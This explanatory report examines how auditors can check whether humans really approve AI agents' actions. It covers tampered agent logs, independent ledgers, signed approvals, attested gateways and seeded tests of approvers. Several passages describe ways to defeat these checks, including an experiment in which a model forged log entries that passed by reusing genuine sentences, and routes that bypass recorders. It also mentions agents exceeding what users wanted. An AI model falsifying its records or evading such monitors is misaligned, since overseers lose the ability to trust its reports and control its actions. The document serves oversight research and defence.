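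Omissions were the hardest to notice, since they leave no suspicious sentence for a reader to doubt. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether each of aider's logs was faithful, it rejected all 14 with the invented paragraph. It rejected only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest logs, a difference too small to be useful.

In 74 to 91% of the main set of runs, the models still correctly identified the software fault that the agent had been working on. An outsider could easily mistake this for an ability to check the log.

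### Gaps that nobody intended

Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call (a model's request to do something, such as run a program) at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects them and requests a single call, but saves neither the model's reply nor its own rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified and found that its logs were missing 37 of 412 tool calls, with gaps in 19 of 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were sent simultaneously, 14 contained a setting that SWE-agent rejects, and 2 remained unexplained.

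These gaps are less serious than a missing email, because SWE-agent had rejected nearly all the calls. But failed attempts also matter to an auditor. If the firm's agent tried five times to send a contract and a filter blocked the first four, a log of only the fifth attempt would look like a routine approval.

A crash can erase the record of an action that did happen. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent's actions may proceed and stores each decision in a hash chain. Databases can be set to report an entry as saved slightly before it reaches the disk. With that setting on, Shaw crashed the database in five runs and lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every chain still passed verification, because the entries that remain after the newest ones are lost still link together correctly.

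The remedy is to save each decision to disk before announcing it, and to refuse to answer if the save fails. Shaw tested this design against 13 kinds of failure, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and found no announced decision missing from the chain. Saving first slows the service down, but on a laptop it could still typically handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer. The email firm handles 2,400 emails in an eight-hour day, so it needs an average of one decision every 12 seconds.

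Shaw's results also show how an auditor could misread a complete log. In the tests, 4,548 decisions reached the requesting program too late to use, and 287 never arrived. The chain therefore contains permissions for actions that may never have taken place, and an auditor should not count these as sent emails. An auditor should also check whether the customer has changed the product's default setting, under which the agent goes ahead if the service gives no answer and leaves a note that nobody authorised the action.

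### Comparing the log with a second record

A harness has to call its model and act on a computer, regardless of what it logs. Dai and colleagues recorded both activities in a ledger outside the harness's control, including every message to and from the model, every program that ran and every file that changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's log, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the log as an invention or a change.

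In the main test, Dai and colleagues set the rules of comparison before collecting any logs, then ran three harnesses a total of 84 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 untouched logs. It reported omissions in 15 of the untouched logs, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent. If the 84 logs are treated as random trials, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. The researchers later added two more harnesses under the same rules and detected 52 of another 56 alterations, with no false alarms in 56 more logs.

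They also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that would pass the check. All 65 newly written entries failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log passed, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. At the email firm, this would be like copying Monday's approval into Tuesday's log. In a second round, a stricter check that matches each ledger entry to the log only once caught all 50 attempts, but it raised a few more false alarms on one harness.

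How useful a record is for checking the log depends on where in the system it is made. In another test, the researchers changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached either the model or the log. The record of messages then contained the same false result as the log, so comparing them would have revealed nothing. The record of programs exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it contained the failure code that the test program had returned.

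This is strong evidence that a second record can expose a false account of what an agent did, but it is not evidence about human approval. The agents worked on coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, and for the three harnesses that normally ask a user to confirm actions, the researchers had answered every request in advance. A similar ledger at the email firm would show that the agent received a confirmation, but not whether it came from Alvarez or a script.

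### Who keeps the second record?

In Zhao's example, the identity team and the IT department keep records that are independent of the agent and the team that runs it. That is enough if the worry is that this team will hide its mistakes from the rest of the firm. But a client may worry that a manager who wants to hide an email could give orders to all three teams, since they have the same employer.

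If the IT department deletes the unapproved email from the gateway's log, the two histories look identical again, and the proof then applies to all the firm's logs together. The identity team could also cover for the agent by adding a permission grant afterwards.

Outside checkpoints make the second trick harder. If the authorisation server sends its latest hash to an outside party every hour, and the identity team inserts a backdated grant a week later, the altered log won't match the hashes the outside party holds. The firm can still change anything it wrote since the last checkpoint, and in Shaw's system that could be several hundred entries. Checkpoints also can't reveal an email that the gateway never logged.

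It is better if a party outside the firm keeps its own record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the AI model supplier's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the main test, and each matched the ledger. An operator who rewrote the ledger could not have changed those copies. For the two harnesses they added later, though, the supplier returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. A model supplier also sees only what passes through the model, so it could not confirm that Alvarez approved a grant or that the gateway delivered an email. And an AI company that runs agents on its own model is both supplier and operator, so its copies would not be an independent record.

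An auditor can also check the log against the emails recipients hold, since the firm cannot delete the copy in a newspaper's inbox. Financial auditors use a similar method when they ask third parties to confirm transactions and then look for those transactions in a company's books. But the auditor needs to know whom to ask, and won't know who received an email that was never logged. This source therefore works best when the evidence comes out without the auditor asking, as when the newspaper publishes the contract.

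Any of these parties could be dishonest, but each one that keeps a separate record is another party the firm would have to persuade to falsify it. An outside company that runs the gateway might falsify its log to keep the firm as a customer, but it would risk losing its other customers. The firm's own IT department doesn't face that risk.

### Actions that bypass the record

Even a gateway that logs accurately can record only what passes through it. An agent with the password to a personal email account could send the contract from there, or it could upload the contract to a file-sharing site, and neither action would appear in the gateway's log. The upload would not violate the claim, which covers only emails.

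*guardscope* (2026) measured this problem for eight ways of placing a control in an agent system. Each control checked only the channels that passed through it. Of 15 paths an agent's action could take, 5 bypassed every design except those in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Even the kernel controls checked only the operations their installers had connected them to. A firm that wants a complete record should therefore put the recorder as close as possible to the point where actions leave the computer.

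It can also block the other routes out of the network. In their main test, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only way out was the recorder, and no connection succeeded by another route in any of the 84 runs. An auditor at the email firm could ask for the same arrangement and try to break it, but the firm could reopen another route after the auditor leaves.

Numbering entries helps reveal losses on channels that pass through a recorder. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating AI agents, recorders separate from the agent number the events on each channel in sequence. If event 17 disappears, the jump from 16 to 18 reveals the loss. The agent must not assign the numbers itself, because it could omit an email and give its number to the next one.

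An auditor with several incomplete records can try to estimate how much is missing from all of them. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the agent's log contains 90 emails, the gateway's log contains 80, and 72 appear in both. The gateway recorded 72 of the agent's 90 logged emails, or 80%. If it recorded the same share of all emails, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. The two logs together contain 98 different emails (90 + 80 − 72), so about two are missing from both.

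Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the software that forwarded the logs. The estimate used two activity logs and a record of the system's final state, such as the files and messages that existed at the end. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting all of those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the two activity logs tended to fail at the same time.

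The method assumes that an action missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other. When Theodoro simulated logs that were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final state did not show, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time. It was also barely wider than before, so an auditor could not have spotted the problem from the output. An operator who hides an email will try to remove it from every record, which violates the assumption as badly as possible. The method is therefore better suited to measuring careless record-keeping than to detecting concealment. It also gives only a number and cannot show whether anyone approved the missing emails.

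### The cost in privacy

Keeping a second record creates another copy of sensitive information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and personal data it retrieved, which makes the log a valuable target for thieves. Dai and colleagues' ledger, for example, holds everything that passed between the harness and the model. At the email firm, that would include the text of every contract the agent summarised.

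Protecting a log from tampering makes its privacy risk worse. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that personal data stays in an audit log once it enters, because deleting an entry breaks the hash chain and firms keep these logs for years. Encryption offers limited relief because the operator, whose conduct is in question, usually holds the key.

Outside checks can expose private data to the checker. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes SealCall, a system that lets an outside service score the risk of an agent's action while the data remain encrypted. The user's side prepares the data, interprets the score and decides whether to proceed. This could keep a client's contract private from the service that checks it. But the client would still have to trust the firm, because the service relies on the firm to submit every action and describe each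 one honestly.

A simpler solution is for the second record to keep only the fields the decision rule needs, as Zhao recommends. For P-7, the gateway needs to record the time, the recipient, the attachment's hash and something that identifies the sender. An auditor can match those against the grants without reading any contracts. The recipients' addresses are still sensitive because they may reveal who the firm's clients are. Hashing the addresses offers little protection, since they are easy to guess.

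Recording less also limits what an auditor can check later. If the log stores only hashes, the auditor can confirm that Alvarez's account approved a particular file for a particular recipient, but someone has to read the file to judge whether Alvarez should have refused.

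## Can signed approvals and trusted hardware prove that a person authorised an action?

The auditor in the previous section compared records after the emails had been sent. The firm could instead have the gateway hold every external email until it receives a signed approval for that exact email. This would block emails that lack approval, whereas a log can only reveal them later.

### One approval, step by step

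Suppose the agent wants to send a contract to Smith. A strong approval could work like this:

1. The agent submits the email to the mail gateway. The gateway holds it, computes the attachment's hash, and signs a short description containing the recipient, the hash and a unique number.
2. The agent passes the description to Alvarez's phone. The phone checks the gateway's signature, fetches the contract, confirms that its hash matches, and displays the contract and the recipient.
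3. Alvarez reads the contract and touches the fingerprint sensor. A security chip in the phone signs the description with a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The gateway checks the signature with Alvarez's public key. It also checks that the description matches the email it is holding and that nobody has used this approval before.
5. The gateway delivers the email, signs a receipt, and stores the receipt with the approval.

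If the agent swaps the attachment after Alvarez signs, the hash won't match. If it submits Monday's approval again on Tuesday, the unique number reveals the reuse. Someone who copies every file on Alvarez's laptop won't get the key.

In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for much of this exchange. It extends OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs limited access to online services. In their example, an agent tries to pay £5,000 to a company. The payment service replies with a signed challenge that describes the payment and expires after five minutes. An authorisation server obtains any approval it needs and issues a token, valid for two minutes, that permits only that payment. The server may narrow the permission but not broaden it. Rosomakho and colleagues do not trust the agent to describe its own action, so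 what the approver sees on screen must be based on the signed challenge.

In this proposal, though, the authorisation server signs the final permission, and Alvarez doesn't have to sign anything. The server's policy determines who must approve, and the approver can be another piece of software that applies a policy. If the server's rules require no further approval, it can issue the token straight away. A valid token therefore shows that the server's conditions were met, but not that a person was involved. An auditor who wants evidence that a person approved should also ask for the approver's own signature.

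Records of refusals matter as much as records of approvals. If Alvarez says no, the server returns an error and issues no token, so a firm that stores only tokens will lose the best evidence that its approvers ever refuse. It will also lose signs that an agent kept resubmitting a rejected email until someone approved it.

### Why a click in the agent's window is not enough

Many agents ask for approval with a button in their own window. In the July 2026 version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They require the agent to tie each confirmation to a grant from an authorisation server before it accesses anything protected. They wrote the document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and the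 six authors include employees of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business.

This is because the agent's software draws the button, receives the click and reports the result, so a faulty or hijacked agent could report a click that never happened. If the authorisation server contacts Alvarez directly, for example through a phone app, the answer doesn't pass through the agent. Kasselman and colleagues also bar the AI model from holding any credentials, because a malicious instruction hidden in a document might make it reveal them.

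Their draft is less strict about proving that Alvarez is the one answering. It recommends passkeys, which are login keys that stay on a person's own devices and resist phishing, but it does not require them. An operator could meet every requirement in the draft while Alvarez logs in with a password that a script can also use.

The existing protocol for sending an approval request to someone's phone assumes that a program starts the exchange when it first asks for access, but agents often need approval halfway through a task. Minutes from a June IETF meeting (IETF, 2026) record some debate over whether to leave these later approvals to individual applications. If that happens, each product may record them in its own way, which would make them harder for auditors to compare.

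The IETF's working group on workload identity (the identity of running programs) has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The new draft is still a working document, which the group can change or abandon.

### Approvals given in advance

Signing every email would take up much of Alvarez's day, so some designs let a person approve a class of actions beforehand. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a signed "mandate", modelled on the contract in Italian civil law under which one person acts for another. The mandate lists the tools an agent may use, the limits on each, and how long the permission lasts. It also gives each permission an oversight class. A manager at the email firm might sign a mandate like this one:

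| Type of email | Oversight class | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| To a colleague | auto | Sends it immediately |
| To a client, with an attachment | confirm | Holds it until a person confirms |
| To a press address | forbid | Blocks it and records the attempt |

The gateway applies these rules without using an AI model and blocks any action the mandate doesn't cover. If the agent hands part of its task to another agent, the new mandate cannot change "confirm" to "auto".

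This helps an outsider because somebody has to sign the decision to let certain emails go out unattended. If the firm advertises that a person approves every external email but its mandate puts client emails under "auto", the client can cite the mandate as evidence against the advertisement. The firm might reply that the manager approved all of those emails in advance, which is a defensible use of the word "approved" but doesn't mean there is a human in the loop.

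An auditor should check the dates on Racioppi's records, because a manager can also ratify an action after the gateway has blocked it or held it for confirmation. The gateway adds the ratification to the log without changing the earlier entry, so the log shows the order of events, but someone who only counted approvals could mistake a ratification for prior approval.

Racioppi also argues that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator, because the servers that carry out actions accept connections only from the gateway. This seems too strong, since the operator usually controls those servers too and could let them accept other connections.

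Payment companies face the same choice between having users approve each action and having them approve in advance. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025, lets AI agents buy things for people. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a "human present" mode, in which the user sees the finished order and signs it, and a "human not present" mode, in which the user signs a set of limits and the agent later signs an order within them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The agent restates the task as it understands it, and the user confirms it with a fingerprint or similar check before the agent proceeds on its own.

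Both modes give the merchant a chain of signatures that leads back to the user, but only the human-present mode requires the user to approve the purchase itself. The user signs the final order in that mode, and the agent signs it in the other, so the merchant can tell who settled on that particular pair of tickets without seeing the agent's logs.

How strongly a signature shows that the user approved an action depends on who holds the key. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In the first, the user has a digital credential from an outside issuer, and the issuer vouches that the signing software obtains consent before signing. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows the user the order, obtains consent and signs with its own key. The company must keep that key away from the agent, but the cryptography does not prevent the company from signing when no user has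 agreed. A merchant who trusts the company may accept this signature, but it gives an outsider no independent evidence for the company's claims about human approval.

AP2 also spreads the evidence among several parties. Whoever accepts or rejects a signed order returns a signed receipt containing the order's hash, and the merchant, the payment network and the source of the payment credentials can each hold part of the record. If these are separate companies, their records are independent of one another, unlike the entries in a single firm's log. But the protocol also permits one company to play every role.

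### Signatures from people outside the firm

Some conditions for a safe action are facts that an approver cannot easily check. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that the institutions that know these facts sign statements about them. (The paper calls these statements attestations, although they need not concern the state of a program or device.) The agent first submits a proposed action to a central hub, which gives the request a random identifier. The agent then collects a signed statement from each institution, containing the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule.

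In one example, before an agent releases new software, a testing service must state that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, a review service must state that there are at least two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a security scanner must report that it found no serious flaws. In another, an agent needs statements from a patient-records system, a drug-interaction service and a licensing authority before it prescribes a controlled drug.

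At the email firm, the client could run one of these services and sign a statement that Smith is entitled to receive the contract. The firm couldn't forge that signature, so the client would no longer have to rely on the firm's account of its own checks. But the client would then be a second approver, and its signature would protect the contract without showing whether Alvarez had read it.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. The hub can confirm who signed a statement but not whether it is true, and someone with a stolen key can sign false statements that look genuine. A fact may change between the check and the action, so each statement expires. An agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. The software example has a further problem, because "two approvals" is itself a claim about human review, and the review service can count approvals more easily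 than it can judge them.

### What is in use

Most of these agent designs are still proposals. Passkeys and OAuth are widely used, but neither was designed to show that a person reviewed an agent's action. Rosomakho and colleagues' scheme is a draft from June 2026. Salfeld-Nebgen has published proof-of-concept code. Racioppi says Mandato is still being built and gives a plan for testing it, but no results yet.

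AP2 is further along. In April 2026, Google released the version that supports payments made without the user present and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. Developers can already run its sample code. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, one of the alliance's working groups will develop AP2 alongside Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's framework. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent as a way for banks and merchants to check what a user authorised without relying on a company's proprietary logs. Neither the donation nor the sample code shows how many real purchases use these signatures.

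### Is the gateway running the right program?

All of these designs need a gateway or server that really does check the signatures. The email firm runs its own gateway, so it could edit the program to let one manager's emails through unsigned. Remote attestation is a way for an outsider to check, from a distance, which program a computer has loaded:

1. Before the program runs, a security chip or a protected part of the processor computes the program's hash, which engineers call its measurement.
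2. The outsider sends a random number. The hardware signs the number and the measurement with a private key that is tied to the device and that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The outsider checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents the firm from replaying an old answer.
4. The outsider compares the measurement with the published value for the approved program.

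Suppose the published value is e41a. If the firm adds a line that exempts one manager, the measurement will change, for example to 90c7, and the outsider will see the mismatch. The outsider can repeat the check every day, or before every email, so a change made after an inspection would show up at the next check.

A matching measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is any good. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles into a program with the value e41a. They have to check the settings just as carefully, because if the list of approvers' public keys is in a separate file that the measurement leaves out, the firm can add a script's key without changing the value. An attacker might also exploit a bug to change what the program does after it has loaded. Finally, an attestation depends on the security of the device that signs it, and trusted hardware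 has had security failures.

Apple has used remote attestation on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only particular servers can read it, and only if those servers attest to running software listed in a public log. Apple publishes the software images so that outside researchers can examine them. Customers don't have to understand any of this, because their devices check automatically and won't send data to a server that fails. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

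Customers still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it designs the chips, certifies each server's key and writes the software, although it says that an outside observer monitors the process of admitting new servers. The attestation covers how a server handles data and doesn't show whether a person at Apple approved anything. The email firm can still learn from Apple that a company can let strangers check which program it runs without giving them access to its customers' data.

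### Proving approval without showing the emails

An attested gateway at the email firm could work similarly. The firm would run the gateway program in a protected part of a processor, where the firm's own administrators could not alter the program or read its memory. When the program started, it would create a signing key, and the hardware would attest that this key belonged to a program with measurement e41a. If the hardware is sound, anything signed with the key must have come from that program.

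The published code would release an external email only after finding a valid, unused approval for that recipient and attachment. At the end of March, the gateway could sign a statement that it had released 52,800 external emails (2,400 on each of 22 working days), each with a prior approval from one of two listed keys. The auditor would check the attestation, the code and the signature on the statement. They would learn how many emails the firm sends, but would not see any recipients or contracts.

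The gateway also has to keep a record of which approvals it has already used. If the firm could restart it from an earlier saved copy, the record would be missing every approval used since then, and the gateway would accept those approvals again. A hardware counter that can only go up would prevent this, as would an outside party that keeps the latest count.

The firm could also run a second gateway that checks nothing, and the first gateway's attestation would still be valid. One remedy uses DKIM, which has mail servers sign outgoing email so that recipients can check which domain it came from. If the firm's only DKIM key existed inside the attested gateway, an email that bypassed the gateway would lack a valid signature from the firm. The firm could publish another DKIM key and use it elsewhere, but anyone who received an email signed with that key would have evidence of the second route.

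The client could go further and control the data by following Apple's example and encrypting the contract folder so that only an attested system can open it. That system would contain both the agent and the gateway, and data could leave only through the gateway. The agent then couldn't send the contract by another route, even if somebody told it to, though a person at the firm with a separate copy still could.

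A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests it as an alternative to hardware attestation for showing that an agent ran an approved calculation correctly. The email firm could use one to prove that every entry in a hashed list of emails has a valid approval, and nobody would need to trust a chip manufacturer. But, as with a hash-chained log, the firm could leave an email off the list without affecting the proof. The attested gateway handles this better because it checks each email as it passes through.

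Racioppi's design lets an auditor read a few emails while the firm keeps the rest private. The log can store only hashes of sensitive details, and the firm can later reveal the details behind entries the auditor picks at random.

### Who used the key, and what did they see?

Even if the gateway works perfectly and the email to Smith has a valid signature from Alvarez's key, a script could have produced that signature if the key is stored in an ordinary file. Hardware makes this harder. The security keys used to log in to websites can include in each signature a marker that somebody touched the device, and another if that person also entered a PIN or gave a fingerprint. A script on a distant server can do neither. But some smart cards stay unlocked after the user enters a PIN once, so a script could obtain more signatures until somebody removed the card.

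A touch is evidence that somebody was there, but it doesn't identify them. A colleague might know Alvarez's PIN, or the phone might accept two people's fingerprints. A device could even press the button on a simple security key. Many passkeys also synchronise between a person's devices, so "Alvarez's key" may also be on a tablet at home.

The firm also decides which public key to record under Alvarez's name. If the identity team creates a key on a server and labels it "Alvarez", every signature made with that key will verify as Alvarez's. Some hardware keys come with a manufacturer's certificate, which an auditor can use to rule out keys held in ordinary software. The auditor can also meet Alvarez, supply a random message and watch the device sign it, which would establish that Alvarez had the key that day.

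Even when Alvarez holds the key, the chip signs whatever data the phone gives it. Most security keys have no screen, and nobody can recognise a contract from its hash, so Alvarez depends on the software that displays the email. A compromised phone could show one contract and have the chip sign another.

An example in AP2's specification of agent authorisation shows the risk. The shopping agent assembles a request for the user's signing software. The request contains the text for the confirmation screen, which describes the purchase of an "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" for $150, and, as separate data, the order and payment that the user is authorising. If the two disagreed and no software compared them, the user would read about the rabbit but authorise something else. Rosomakho and colleagues' rule that the display must come from the signed challenge is a good defence if the display software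 follows it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* lists forged mandates and coerced agents among the protocol's vulnerabilities and recommends hardware-backed keys as one protection. Such keys should make signatures harder to forge, but they do little to protect a user who has been shown the wrong order.

They also can't help if the display is accurate but Alvarez signs without reading it. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. Very short times would suggest that the approvers weren't reading. Long times would be more encouraging, but an approver might just have been away from the screen.

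## Does the person who approves actually decide?

Even if the gateway works, Alvarez holds the key and the screen displays the right contract, a signature proves only that Alvarez exercised formal authority, the right to approve. Real authority depends on whose knowledge settled the outcome, and Aghion and Tirole's economic model can be used to calculate how often the subordinate has it.

In the model, a principal has the right to decide, and a subordinate (the agent) proposes a project. The principal learns enough to pick the best project with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she prefers and overrules the agent if they disagree. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal because she would expect to do worse by guessing. The agent therefore has real authority when the agent is informed and the principal is not,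 which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the principal always keeps the right to overrule.

Suppose Alvarez learns enough to judge one email in five (*E* = 0.2), and the firm's AI agent has the information it needs for nine in ten (*e* = 0.9). The AI agent then has real authority 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and Alvarez has it 20% of the time. In the other 8%, neither has enough information and, in the model, they do nothing. If Alvarez could judge half of the emails, the agent's share would fall to 45%.

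Rubber-stamping can be reasonable in this model. If *B* is the value to the principal of her best project, and α is the fraction of *B* that she expects from the agent's favourite, then she gains (1 − α*e*)*B* from being informed. When *e* is 0.9, being informed is worth 55% of *B* with a poorly aligned agent (α = 0.5) but only 19% with a well-aligned one (α = 0.9), so a principal with other things to do will check the well-aligned agent less. Overload and urgency also reduce checking, and an agent that produces 2,400 emails a day creates a lot of both.

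The model overstates Alvarez's power in one respect, because its principal can carry out a project of her own and Alvarez can only block one. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the same theory to AI, argues that a system can acquire real authority by choosing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. If the agent offers two drafts and leaves out a third that Alvarez would have preferred, Alvarez can read both carefully and still have little say in the outcome.

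An approval log does not contain *E*, but a seeded test can help to estimate it.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The largest such test concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares those users with "auto mode", in which an AI model checks each command instead.

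A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no consequences because the researchers had changed only the displayed text.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check, applied to the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people refused 6 that it had allowed. Both blocked 137, and neither blocked 110. If the firm had used both checks, adding the person would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

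People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. An approver at the email firm handles 50 requests in about 20 minutes.

The study is good evidence that people can approve commands with almost no review, but the exact figures may not apply to other workplaces. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, and they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. An employee whose own database is at risk might look harder. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably have fooled more people.

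Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The comparison also omits how often safe commands were blocked, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a previous version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people with something at stake do catch some mistakes. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises users to review such changes themselves.

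Under auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Because of the change of default, a firm that truthfully advertised a human in the loop in July could have had none by September after changing only its software version.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the rate alone is weak evidence. Anthropic partly acknowledges this when it says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

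Here are three ways Alvarez could approve 970 of 1,000 emails. In each case, an auditor then plants 20 bad emails among the rest.

| What Alvarez does | Bad emails among the 1,000 | Bad emails refused | Bad emails sent | Planted emails refused, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every email and refuses the bad ones | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Reads one in five and refuses the bad ones | 150 | 30 | 120 | 4 |
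| Reads none and refuses 30 at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | 0.6 |

Each row combines a different level of care in Alvarez's reading with a different number of bad emails, but the approval rate is 97% in all of them. An auditor can tell the rows apart with a seeded test because the auditor knows all 20 planted emails are bad.

Users treat plans differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They probably read plans and skim commands, but they may also reject a plan because they would like the work done another way, which is seldom a reason to reject a command to list some files. The 39% is better evidence that users influence the agent than that they check its work carefully, since at least in those cases their answers changed what the agent did next.

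The 97% also leaves out actions that users had arranged not to be asked about. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is inside.

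### How to run a seeded test

The planted proposals have to be ones that a competent reviewer would refuse, which are hard to choose because people disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If Alvarez approves a borderline email, it may be a difference of opinion. The auditor can avoid this by planting only flagrant errors, but a perfect score would then be weak evidence that Alvarez catches subtle ones. It would help to have several experts judge the planted emails beforehand and to report the results by difficulty.

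The auditor should also count the good emails that Alvarez refuses during the test. Otherwise an approver could get full marks by refusing everything.

Planting too many bad emails changes what the test measures, because reviewers who keep finding errors will start to look for them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked volunteers to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Even those who saw only a bare prompt refused 45% of the unsafe ones, over three times the rate in Anthropic's study. The two tasks differed in many ways, so the share of unsafe requests may not explain the gap, but reviewers don't usually expect half of what they see to be unsafe. Planting one bad email a week is more realistic, but it takes five months to produce 20 results. Even if Alvarez refuses all 20, that is too few trials to rule out a true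 miss rate of up to about 14%.

If people miss more after 50 prompts, a test at nine in the morning will overstate how much they catch over the whole day. The auditor should spread the planted emails across the day and across all the approvers. The gateway has to stop any that Alvarez approves from reaching a real recipient.

That last requirement means somebody at the firm has to know about the test and could warn the approvers. A client can avoid this by writing from an unfamiliar address and asking the agent to send the client's own contract there. If the contract arrives, the firm has failed the test, whoever or whatever approved the email. If it does not arrive, the client has learned less, because the agent may have declined the request before Alvarez saw it.

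Passing a seeded test also doesn't prove that a person did the reviewing. An auditor who plants a bad email and sees it refused can rule out blind approval. But a high score should, if anything, raise the suspicion that an AI model is doing the reviewing through Alvarez's account, since the automated check in Anthropic's study caught over six times as many dangerous commands as people did. To establish that Alvarez made the judgement, the auditor would have to watch Alvarez take the test.

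### Measuring influence with entropy

Some researchers have tried to measure a person's influence from ordinary decisions, without planting anything. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has 0.

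Let *Z* be the final outcome and *Y* the machine's recommendation. *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the outcome, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the entropy that remains once we know the recommendation. The person's share of responsibility is

*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The score is 0 if the recommendation settles the outcome, leaving no uncertainty, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the recommendation.

Suppose the firm's agent labels 1,000 drafts, half of them "send" and half "hold", and Alvarez has the final word on each.

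| What Alvarez does | *H*(*Z*) | *H*(*Z*\|*Y*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses 50 labels of each kind | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ignores the labels and tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, Alvarez reverses one label in ten, so the remaining entropy is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits. Half of the drafts still go out, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit and the score is 0.47.

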